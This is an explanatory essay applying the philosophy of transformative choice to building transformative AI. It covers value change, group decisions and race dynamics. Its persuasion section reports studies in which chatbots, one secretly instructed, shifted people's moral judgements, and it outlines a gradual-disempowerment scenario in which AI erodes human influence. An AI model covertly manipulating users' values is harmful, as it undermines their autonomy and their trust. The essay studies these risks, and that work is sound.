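# Building transformative AI as a collective transformative choice for humanity

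## Transformative choices and transformative AI

A transformative choice is a decision in which at least one option would both teach the chooser something she could learn only through experience and change what she cares about. Deciding whether to have a first child is the usual example. The standard theory of rational decision counts an option as rational when it best serves what the chooser wants. Transformative choices interest philosophers because it is unclear how to apply this test when what she wants depends on which option she takes.

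Most of the literature on transformative choice is about individuals. Humanity as a whole could face a similar difficulty if artificial intelligence becomes powerful enough to change both how people live and what they think is worth living for. People alive today would then be deciding whether to create a world whose inhabitants would judge it by values that the decision helped shape.

The idea of a transformative choice has two main sources. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, wrote in the mid-1980s about decisions too big for ordinary decision theory. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, gave the subject its present shape in *Transformative Experience* (2014), and most of the current debate responds to her.

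### Two kinds of change

Paul's best-known case is the choice to become a vampire. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), Dracula appears to a woman at midnight and offers her a single, brief chance to join the undead. She has been expecting him, and has toured castles in Romania and talked to vampires, who are charming and think the choice is easy. A friend who has already turned admits that the idea of drinking blood disgusted him beforehand, but he says that nobody can understand the value of being a vampire without becoming one, and that he is sure she will be happy. She knows as much about being a vampire as any human can, but she still does not know what it would be like. She also has to wonder whether the bite has twisted the desires of everyone who recommends it.

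Accepting would change her in two ways. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* when it is of a kind new to the person and teaches her what it is like, which no description could have done. It is *personally transformative* when it changes a core preference, and with it what she cares about or how she defines herself. A transformative experience does both, and a transformative choice is a choice about whether to have one. One kind of change can happen without the other. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul mentions a first taste of Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, which teaches something new but rarely changes anybody's life.

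To show that information may be of little help, she borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has never left a black-and-white room but has learned all the physical facts about colour. When Mary walks out and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Until then she cannot tell whether the sight will delight or frighten her, or how strongly.

Paul thinks that people who have never had a child are in Mary's position. Suppose a couple are healthy, solvent and willing, and have only to decide whether to have a child. The usual advice is to picture life with and without one and choose the better. Looking after a niece teaches them how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but not what it is like to have a child of their own. Having one may also change how much they care about their careers, their own welfare and each other. On this view, somebody who stays childless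 because she imagined parenthood and disliked it has chosen no more rationally than somebody who has a child because she imagined it and liked it.

Paul limits this claim to people who base their decision on what their future would be like for them, and she sets moral considerations aside. A decision about AI would depend much more on considerations such as safety, justice and the distribution of power. Her point about unknowable experience therefore applies less directly to AI than her point about changed preferences. She adds, however, that the unknown value of an experience could outweigh everything else.

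### Where the expected-utility rule breaks down

Decision theorists usually express rational choice as a calculation. For an act *a* with possible outcomes *o*, the expected utility is

EU(a) = Σ p(o|a) · u(o)

where p(o|a) is the probability of outcome *o* if the person does *a*, u(o) is the utility of that outcome (a number for how much she values it), and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, sets out the procedure. The chooser takes one option and values each of its possible outcomes, estimates how probable each one is, multiplies value by probability and adds up the products. She then does the same for every other option and picks the one with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* works through a bet of $100 on a team that has a 50% chance of winning, where a win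 brings $105. The expected value is 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = $2.50. Not betting is worth nothing, so the rule favours the bet.

Epistemic transformation leaves u(o) blank. A prospective parent may have good statistics on how often parents report joy or exhaustion, and so a reasonable p, but on Paul's view she has no defensible number to multiply it by. Ordinary ignorance of the odds is a milder problem, and decision theorists have rules for it. The maximin rule, for instance, favours the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and it uses no probabilities. It does need values for the outcomes, so it cannot rescue her either. (Many philosophers reply that testimony or imagination can supply at least a rough value.)

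A person's preferences define her utility function, as Marcus Arvan explains in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), and the expected utility formula takes only one such function. If a personal transformation changes her core preferences, she has two, u_before and u_after, which may rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. Expected utility can be calculated with either, and the formula doesn't determine which one to use.

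Better forecasting would not remove this second problem. In a note to *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because he feared becoming boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. He eventually had a child and became boring as he had predicted, but he was happy. He came to approve of having preferences that, before the birth, he had not wanted to acquire. She suggests that whether he chose rightly depends on who is asking and on whether we answer for the man before the birth or the man after it.

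### The marks of a big decision

Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an essay from 1984/85, had compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Her word for making a very large decision is "opting". Her examples include Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and people who defected from the Eastern bloc to the West. Such decisions have four marks:

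- The decision changes the core of the person. Every choice changes people a little, but this one shifts their beliefs and utilities abruptly.
- It cannot be undone. The way back is closed or ruinously expensive, and the person who might want to take it is no longer the one who set out.
- The person takes it knowingly, believing that she has a real choice between viable alternatives and that it will change her for good. (People can also drift into a changed life by small steps.)
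- The rejected option stays in her mind, and she may measure the success of her life against it.

The first mark is the one that makes opting a problem for rational choice. A person reasons from a set of beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls her "rationality base". Ordinary learning changes particular parts of this base, and decision theorists can calculate how a change in one belief should affect the others. Opting changes how the person assigns probabilities and values. Ullmann-Margalit likens this to a gestalt switch, in which the background of a picture suddenly becomes its subject. The chooser cannot work out the new base from the old one, which is all she has to reason with. Paul's complaint is slightly different. In Arvan's comparison, Ullmann-Margalit's chooser has no *stable* utility function, whereas Paul's has one that is undefined until she has had the experience.

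Ullmann-Margalit confined her essay to personal decisions, leaving out those that people make in an official role and that mostly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war. Building very powerful AI would resemble going to war more than a personal decision, since a few people would act and everybody would live with the result. Her four marks may still fit such a decision, but showing this would require an argument she did not offer.

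### What makes AI transformative

The use of "transformative" in discussions of AI has a separate origin. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as possible future AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) discuss this alongside looser definitions, such as Allan Dafoe's, which covers AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. Karnofsky's definition sets a high bar. The agricultural revolution took people from hunting and gathering to large settled societies, and the industrial revolution began the self-sustaining growth that continues today, while electricity on its own did neither. His definition doesn't require the AI to be humanlike, because it concerns effects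 on society.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a technology transformative only if it causes change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Doing away with electricity today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, and nuclear weapons have permanently altered how great powers weigh their decisions. They apply the related term "lock-in" to technologies that have become very hard to abandon, such as the QWERTY keyboard, but it applies equally to values or institutions that have become very hard to change.

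Transformative AI therefore meets one of Ullmann-Margalit's conditions almost by definition, because building it would be irreversible. It does not automatically meet her condition that the decision change the core of the person. AI might multiply economic output many times over while leaving what people care about roughly unchanged. Building it would then be a momentous decision but not a transformative choice in Paul's sense, which would require AI to change people's values as well as their circumstances.

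Decision theorists represent both preferences and values with the utility function u, but the two differ. A preference is a ranking of options, such as a human teacher over an AI tutor. A value is something a person considers important, and she can use it to criticize her own preferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists core preferences and values separately among the things that a transformative experience changes. Preferences often change while values stay the same. For example, a parent who learns from her child's progress that the AI tutor teaches better may switch to it without valuing education any differently.

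In Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a socialist who stands to inherit a fortune fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens, a request that a change in his taste in food would not warrant. Building AI would be a collective transformative choice if it changed values across a whole society as deeply as he feared his own would change, whether people lost ideals or gained them.

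### The same choice for a civilization

The question is then whether humanity can rationally decide to build AI that would change the values by which later people judge the decision. Writers on AI have begun to apply the philosophy of transformative choice to related problems. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) applies the work of Ullmann-Margalit and Paul to people and groups who make life-shaping decisions with the help of AI. Ji worries that rankings and recommendations preserve the appearance of a meaningful choice while people lose the capacity to make one. This worry concerns decisions made once AI is in use, which come after the decision whether to build it.

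The choice to build transformative AI also differs from personal transformative choices in who it changes. A mother is, strictly speaking, the same person before and after the birth, whereas many of the people who would live with transformative AI are not yet born. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares choosing for one's future selves to allocating resources between different people, and in humanity's case the later people literally are different people.

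In a small example, humanity can build transformative AI or not, and three groups score both options from 0 to 10.

| Who is judging | Build | Do not build |
|---|---|---|
| People now | 3 | 6 |
| Later people, if AI is built | 9 | 2 |
| Later people, if AI is not built | 2 | 7 |

The scores are made up and are not forecasts. They also rest on the large assumption that a 6 from people now and a 6 from later people represent the same amount of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether such comparisons succeed even between one person's earlier and later selves.

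The numbers could be explained as follows. People now value skilled work and making their own decisions, and they expect AI to take away much of both. People who grow up with AI care little for either and love forms of company and leisure that nobody has yet had, so a world without AI seems poor to them. If humanity instead declines to build AI, later generations grow attached to the way of life this protects and score it slightly higher than their ancestors did, so declining shapes people too. Ullmann-Margalit allowed for something similar in personal choices, where someone who turns down a new life may find that the old one is not quite what it was before the offer.

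Both outcomes in the story are *self-ratifying*, meaning that each shapes the values of the people who follow so that they approve of it. If humanity builds transformative AI, those people score building 9 and not building 2. If it does not, they score not building 7 and building 2. Whichever choice humanity made, a survey a century later would find most people glad of it, much as Dracula's visitor found the vampires glad.

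This problem does not depend on uncertainty. If every outcome in the table is certain, each probability is 1 and expected utility is simply the score. The rule then favours not building by 6 to 3 on the scores of people now, building by 9 to 2 on the scores of people who would live with AI, and not building by 7 to 2 on the scores of people who would live without it. It gives an answer for each row but no reason to prefer one row to another.

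The three main candidates for a standard are present, later and idealized values. Present values are what people care about when they make the choice, shown in the first row of the example. Later values are what the people living after the choice will care about, and one can use them alone or weigh them together with present values. Idealized values are what people would care about if they had better information and had reflected under specified good conditions, and they may match none of the rows.

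## How AI could change what people value

In the example of the three groups, people who grow up with AI have different values from people today. That was an assumption, and building AI would be a transformative choice only if something like it is true.

Values would change without AI too. Danaher points out in *Axiological Futurism* that most societies long regarded slaves and women as morally inferior to adult, property-owning men, and that this view lost its dominance during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. He adds that people who write about the future often imagine enormous technological change while leaving human values much as they are. Testing whether AI changes values therefore means comparing what people in 2100 would value if humanity built transformative AI and if it did not. No experiment can make that comparison, so researchers can only study the routes by which AI might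 change values. They have plenty of data on persuasion but little beyond argument on the other routes.

### What counts as a change of values

A useful vocabulary comes from van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*. Following the American pragmatist John Dewey, they treat values as tools for evaluating situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and partly share with others. A new technology can put people in a situation that feels wrong before anybody can say why. They try their existing values on it, and van de Poel and Kudina distinguish three results:

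- *Value dynamism*: people reinterpret a value for the case at hand. When Google introduced Glass, a headset with a built-in camera, in 2013, the company understood privacy as the wearer's control over her own data. This was no help to people nearby, who couldn't tell whether she was filming them, and they worked out other ideas of what privacy required.
- *Value adaptation*: the reinterpretation spreads to other cases until the shared value itself has changed. Europe's "right to be forgotten" dates from 2014, after years in which old photographs and long-served sentences had followed people around the internet.
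- *Value emergence*: existing values don't help, and a new one forms. German foresters had a word for sustainability in 1713, but it became a global concern only after a United Nations report in 1987.

The two philosophers admit that the boundaries between these categories are blurry. The right to be forgotten could fit any of the three, because British law had allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind since 1974. People may also keep all their values but rank them differently. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety became more important relative to privacy and economic welfare, then later lost some of that importance.

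The type of value change one expects matters a good deal for a choice about AI. If later people only apply privacy to a new device, they will judge by the same standard as people today. If the value adapts, they will use the same word for a changed standard. If a new value emerges, they will judge by something to which people today give no weight. For example, someone deciding in 1750 whether to build more steam engines could hardly have counted unsustainability as a drawback.

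### Persuasion and advice

AI could change people's values most directly through conversation. People discuss their opinions and problems with AI systems, and the systems influence what they think. Over many conversations, this influence might extend to their values.

AI can change people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments (with design and analysis fixed beforehand) involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured each effect against a control group who had chatted with an AI about something non-political. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted ratings by 8.3 points, and AI shifted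 them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while AI produced nearly 300 almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

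The follow-up matters more for values. In September 2026 the researchers asked people from the policy experiments to rate the proposals again, and 2,782 did, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is surprising that a quarter of an hour with a chatbot had any effect after so long, but the effect is small and the follow-up was not preregistered. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more out of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound these effects. Whether AI could change values in this way depends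 on the answer, because people who use AI for advice do so repeatedly.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). One act was a manager promoting his relative despite her poor work. After rating each of four acts, participants discussed it for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient judges harsher. After each of the other four, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

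Both kinds of persuasion worked. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, average ratings of the wrongs they had judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the chat and 6.81 at the follow-up. Of these people, 26 had also judged some wrongs leniently, and their average ratings of those wrongs rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67.

The immediate shifts look real, since ratings barely moved after a neutral chat. The two-week result is harder to interpret, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme answers tend to drift there anyway when people answer the same question twice. In the neutral condition, the harsher ratings did drift down over the two weeks. Teng and colleagues reply that the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed low, but the drift had by then narrowed the difference between the two conditions. Participants also didn't consistently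 change their minds about how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved. A person may also come to excuse one manager's nepotism without caring any less about fairness.

### From a changed opinion to a changed value

People sometimes change their answers to moral questions even when no AI tries to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which came up twice in every session. Participants changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison, and more often when the patients' claims were closely balanced. A researcher who measured moral judgements before and after a month of chatbot use, without a control group, could easily mistake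 such changes for the influence of AI.

Some of the instability followed a pattern, with many participants relying on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been getting tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from records of people's choices, and would need to ask people for their reasons. The same difficulty would arise if AI changed what people value.

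*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly, using a questionnaire based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranges nineteen values in a circle according to which ones go together and which compete. Values on one side, such as ambition and independence, have a personal focus, while those on the other, such as tradition and concern for others, have a social focus.

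In the experiment, 200 American adults advised people with real dilemmas in three rounds, filling in the questionnaire each time. In the second round, some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The other participants read a fixed text that the same models had helped to produce. Compared with the readers, those who talked to a model shifted towards personal values by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small-to-medium effect. By the third round, in which nobody used AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

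Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values that are active in a particular judgement from a person's lasting priorities, which usually change slowly over years. Their experiment changed the active values. Even a temporary change can have permanent results if it happens during a big decision. For example, someone might talk to a chatbot about a better job in another city and accept it while her career matters more to her than usual. She would still be living there when her old priorities returned.

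Studies that last longer than one sitting tend to measure things other than values. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier sessions or knew the person's answers to a survey. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on this personal information. Taking advice from AI could also affect how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people. That might matter for values in the long run, since people learn many of their values from those they turn to for advice, but the study did not measure values, and five days would have been too short to see them change.

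To show persuasively that AI changes people's values in a lasting way, researchers would need to follow heavy users for years and compare them with similar people who used little AI. They would also need to find changed priorities across many unrelated matters, including ones the users had never discussed with a chatbot. None of the experiments described above comes close to this, and the comparison will get harder as people who avoid AI become rarer and less typical in other ways.

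### New options and old norms

AI could change people's values even if it never discusses values with anyone. Many norms protect people from some harm, and a technology that removes the harm also removes a reason to keep the norm.

The contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960, is an example. Sex outside marriage had carried a serious risk of pregnancy, and women had borne most of the consequences. Parents therefore had a practical reason to teach their daughters chastity, in addition to any religious ones. The pill greatly reduced the risk. As more people ignored the norm, ignoring it became less shocking, and the next generation had less reason to learn it. Hopster (2022) notes in *Future value change* that chastity has lost much of its moral significance in the West since the sexual revolution of the 1960s.

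The pill was one of several causes of the sexual revolution. Penicillin had already made syphilis curable, and more women were earning their own living. Values also affected who could use the pill, since some American states restricted unmarried people's access to contraceptives until the Supreme Court ruled against this in 1972. It is hard to say how much the pill contributed, but the case shows how a new option can weaken a value over a few decades without anyone having to argue people out of it.

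People admire diligence partly because somebody has to do the work. If machines could do nearly all of it, people might come to value diligence less, as happened with chastity, or diligence might survive as a matter of taste. Similarly, people with AI companions might lose less by neglecting their friends, and so feel less obligation to them. These are guesses, and technology can also make people value something more. When cheap digital storage made forgetting rare, Europeans came to value it enough to create a legal right to be forgotten.

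### Competition once human labour matters less

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how AI could change what people value by changing institutions first. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have had selfish reasons to keep people educated, healthy and fairly content. If AI did most of the work, these reasons would weaken. A company that kept people in charge out of respect for their judgement might lose business to one that did not. A country that taxed its AI industry heavily to support its citizens might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

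Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. People have always created culture and passed it on, and ideas that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them. AI systems could increasingly create and spread culture instead, and ideas could then spread whether or not they were good for people.

Competition could change whose values have influence or what people value, and the two are easy to confuse. In the first case, values that no longer helped anyone compete might lose their influence while people went on holding them. A retired teacher, for example, may care as much as ever about craftsmanship even if no one pays for it any more. In the second case, people might come to admire whatever succeeds and teach their children to admire it too.

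No experiment has tested the argument, and pensioners are an obvious counterexample. Rich countries spend a great deal on them, although most have stopped working. Pensioners vote, they have children who love them, and younger people expect to be old one day. People disagree about whether such protections would survive once human work was worth little. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to erode, because a state that no longer depends on its citizens has less reason to listen to them. A sceptic can answer that citizens would still control the state when the change began and could write protections into law before they lost their leverage. How long they would have depends on how quickly AI replaced them and how fierce the competition was, and nobody has good estimates of either.

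### Models and people learning from each other

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, also from 2025, that AI might hold values in place. Language models learn from what people write. People then pick up ideas from the models, and developers train the next models on some of what those people write. Each time this repeats, common views could become more common and the rest could fade, much as in an echo chamber.

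Qiu and colleagues formalized the idea and simulated the loop with language models. They also examined records of real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the diversity of ideas in them dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a new version may attract different users or suit different tasks, and people may discuss a narrower range of ideas with a chatbot without caring about a narrower range of things. Rahman and colleagues looked for convergence directly and did not detect it in their participants' values or advice, even though all the participants had been nudged the same way. But they tested the effect of only one conversation, which is weak evidence about a process that would take years.

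If the hypothesis is right, AI might keep people's values in 2100 much the same as they are today, when without AI those values might have changed. Had such a loop started in 1800, with models trained on the writings of slave-owning societies, it could have slowed the decline of the moral attitudes that Danaher describes. In the earlier example, the people who live with AI and the people who live without it would still score the outcomes differently, because only the second group's values would have changed.

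### New generations

A society's values can change completely without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that 70% of adults today think skilled work is central to a good life, and that only 30% of people who grow up with transformative AI will think so. When the second group makes up half of all adults, the overall share will be 50%. Once it has replaced the first group, the share will be 30%. (The numbers are again made up.)

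New generations matter mostly because they could make the other effects permanent. The effects in the persuasion experiments may have faded partly because the adults already had settled opinions and priorities. A child who has talked to AI since she learned to speak has no earlier outlook to return to. She would also take the new options for granted. The pill probably changed the values of people born after 1960 more than those of their grandparents, who had already absorbed the old rules.

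It is too early to test this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so children who have lived with it since birth are all under four. History offers some indirect support. The moral standing of slaves and women took much longer than a lifetime to change, so most people who held the later view must never have held the earlier one.

### Forecasting the direction

Danaher calls the systematic study of how human values could change *axiological futurism*. (An axiology is a theory of what is good and bad.) He pictures a space of possible value systems and asks how a civilization might move through it. For example, a society may care a lot or a little about equal opportunities, and a lot or a little about equal outcomes, which gives four possible positions. Once researchers have mapped such positions, they can ask what might push a society from one to another.

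Danaher's aim is closer to scenario planning than to forecasting. People would prepare for several futures without claiming to know which one will come. Some critics would say even this is too ambitious, because people cannot think outside their own moral outlook. Danaher replies that historians describe worldviews they do not share. He accepts that a prediction may influence what it predicts. For example, someone who favors a society without privacy can predict that it is coming and use the prediction to argue for new laws.

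Hopster worries that the space is too large to be useful, and proposes limiting it to *realistic possibilities*. These must be consistent with existing knowledge, and there must be some positive reason to take them seriously, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. Danaher's own example of a far-fetched future, in which people value only the pleasure of scratching their knees, isn't strictly ruled out but has nothing to support it. Hopster also warns against starting from a fixed list of goods. A list made a century ago might have left out sustainability and would probably have included chastity.

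By this test, AI could realistically change values across a society. The evidence is stronger for change through new options and new generations, which has precedents, than for change through persuasion, whose measured effects on adults mostly fade. This is enough to take seriously the idea that building AI would be a transformative choice, but not enough to assume that it would be.

The direction is much less clear. Teng and colleagues used the same chatbot to make people either harsher or more lenient, so the effect of persuasion on a society would depend largely on who wrote the instructions. Fierce competition would favour values that help a group acquire and use AI. A feedback loop would favour values that were already popular, while new options would undermine some of them. Nobody knows which of these forces would be strongest. The shift towards personal values that Rahman and colleagues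 found comes closest to a forecast, because models from three companies moved people the same way. However, the shift had disappeared by the next task.

Hopster suggests that people using such scenarios to make decisions should spend less effort estimating how likely each one is. He takes the idea from climate science, where researchers facing deep uncertainty look for realistic outcomes that would be especially harmful. Almost everyone agrees on what harm rising seas would do, but people living before and after a change in values may disagree about whether it did any harm.

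## Whether humanity can make the choice

Dracula makes his offer to one woman, and she can accept or refuse it. Nobody could put the choice about transformative AI to humanity in the same way, because its eight billion members want different things and no person or institution can answer for all of them. Humanity might therefore end up with transformative AI without having chosen it, or a few people might choose it for everybody else.

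### What it takes for a group to choose

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit describe an agent as something that has a picture of how things are and goals for how they should be, and acts on that picture to further its goals. Their simplest example is a small robot that finds fallen cylinders on a table and sets them upright. A group is an agent if its members jointly meet these conditions. A company usually qualifies, since its board settles on aims and its staff act on them, but the people on a crowded beach do not, because they have no common goal.

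A group also has to keep its judgements reasonably consistent, which can be difficult even if every member is consistent. Suppose the three members of a committee agree to build an AI system only if it would be safe and everyone would share the benefits.

| | Safe? | Benefits shared? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
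| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

For each condition, a majority thinks that the system meets it, but a majority also opposes building the system. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can rule out such results if it gives all members an equal say and settles every question by the same rule, looking only at members' views on that question. If the committee voted only on the two conditions and let the decision follow from them, it would build a system that two of its three members opposed. List and Pettit conclude that a group with a workable procedure can hold judgements that differ from those of most of its members, and for this reason they regard it as an agent in its own right.

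Humanity falls well short of this standard. It has no procedure for turning everyone's opinions about AI into one judgement, and no body that could make states and companies act on the result. The United Nations General Assembly comes closest, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind its members.

Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, is more hopeful. He describes a civilization as a cohesive social structure whose members coordinate over long periods and large areas, and so change their surroundings in an organized way. He thinks a civilization can have a character. Vikings, for example, settled opportunistically where they had spent the winter, while Greek cities planned their colonies. He thinks a civilization can also have virtues, such as patience, if its institutions restrain short-term impulses for good reasons. Concern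 for the environment developed in roughly this way, as scientists noticed dangers, activists publicized them, and governments responded with laws and treaties.

An old objection is that individuals make choices but humanity as a whole does not. The Victorian writer Winwood Reade called man a free agent as an individual but "the offspring of necessity" as a species. Gas molecules move in complicated ways, but their movements average out into a pressure and a temperature that obey simple laws. If human choices averaged out too, history would take the same course whatever anyone decided. Sandberg replies, following the philosopher Karl Popper, that nobody can predict new ideas, and that some of them spread until they change the world. The outcome of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which created the International Monetary Fund and made the dollar the world's reserve currency, depended on who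 attended and partly on chance.

This is a good answer to the claim that history has only one possible course. It does less to show that humanity chooses, because the delegates at Bretton Woods were making decisions for billions of people who had no say. Sandberg himself doubts that humanity is autonomous at present, since independent states answer to no common authority. He thinks it is slowly becoming more so, and that AI might help by improving coordination. But if humanity needed transformative AI in order to make collective choices, it would gain the ability too late to decide whether to build it. (Weaker AI might still help people decide about stronger AI.)

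### Voting in circles

Even a world assembly that could enforce its decisions might be unable to find out what humanity wanted. Suppose three equally large blocs have to decide whether to build transformative AI now, later or never.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Now | Later | Never |
| Bloc B | Later | Never | Now |
| Bloc C | Never | Now | Later |

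Bloc A believes that every year of delay means more deaths that AI could have prevented. Bloc B wants to wait until AI is safe, and would give it up rather than hurry. Bloc C would prefer a world without AI, but thinks that if it has to come, it should come before people have built enough computers to make the change sudden.

Blocs A and C prefer now to later, A and B prefer later to never, and B and C prefer never to now. Each option therefore loses to another by two blocs to one, and the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

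The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. If the assembly first decides between now and later, now wins and then loses to never. If it starts with later and never, later wins and then loses to now. If it starts with never and now, never wins and then loses to later. The option that enters in the second round always wins, so whoever sets the agenda decides whether humanity builds AI.

Cycles of this kind arise only when people disagree in an unusual way. If bloc C preferred later to now, later would beat both of the other options and the assembly would have a stable answer. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority preferences do not cycle if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Dates lie along a line, and most people who want no AI would probably rather have it late than soon. Bloc C's reasoning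 is not absurd, though, and when people disagree about safety, jobs and national power at once, their preferences may not fit on a single line.

A cycle would be especially serious here because choosing "now" is irreversible, whereas an assembly that chooses "later" or "never" can vote again the following year. If the assembly kept voting and the order of the votes varied, it would eventually choose "now".

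### Futures that nobody chose

Competition could lead to transformative AI before humanity has collectively chosen to build it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future *evolutionary* if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win territorial conflicts. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases, and most people would probably have rejected the change if asked. This is a discouraging precedent for transformative AI, which Karnofsky defined by comparison with the agricultural revolution.

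An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad. Assadi counts a compromise among the most powerful actors as a choice, so a chosen future may not be anyone's ideal, and a few governments could choose it for humanity without consulting most people.

Assadi identifies three conditions that might allow humanity to choose:

- A world government could forbid practices that bring a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. It could also become a tyranny, and a very stable one, because it would have no rivals to fall behind.
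- Separate actors could coordinate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for them and moved along by one place each day. They enforced the system themselves.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their competitors. Some Andaman Islanders kept their way of life because farming peoples could not yet reach them by sea.

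If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

For example, someone might put these probabilities at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. Their product is 0.336, so they should think there is at least a one-in-three chance of an evolutionary future. To bring this lower bound below 5% by changing only the second number, they would have to lower the chance that coordination fails from 60% to about 9%. The calculation leaves out the possibility that humanity dies out first.

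A critic could deny that competition is so powerful. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Assadi accepts that there are many such cases today. He suggests that competitive pressure may have weakened because wealth gives people resources to spare and technology changes before the most competitive practices can take over, but that this may be temporary.

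A collective decision about AI would depend mostly on coordination. A world government is unlikely to form in time, and a country without advanced AI might struggle to defend itself against one that had it. Waiting for a better moment is also risky, because people who later gained the power to choose might base their choice on values shaped by competition.

### Racing when everyone would rather wait

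Suppose that two AI developers can each race or wait, and that each scores the possible results from 1 to 4.

| | The other waits | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| I wait | 3 | 1 |
| I race | 4 | 2 |

Both developers would rather both wait, which scores 3 each, than both race, which scores 2 each. But each scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Developers can end up in it just by caring about winning and about not losing, even if none of them is reckless or malicious.

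A small change in the scores makes the problem much easier. A developer that feared losing control of its own AI might score racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then race only if it expected the other developer to race. Two such developers would need only to trust each other to wait, and reliable inspections could provide that trust. In the original version, inspections would not be enough, because each developer would want to race even if it were certain that the other was waiting. Outsiders cannot easily tell which situation real developers are in, since in both cases the developers could sincerely say that they would like everyone to slow down.

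Courts can usually enforce agreements between companies, but no court can reliably enforce agreements between sovereign states. Assadi considers other ways for states to bind themselves. One is a deposit that a party loses if it breaks the agreement. Some researchers have proposed such deposits for climate treaties. In the first version of the race, a deposit worth 2 points would reduce the scores for racing from 4 and 2 to 2 and 0. Waiting would still score 3 and 1, so it would be better whatever the other developer did.

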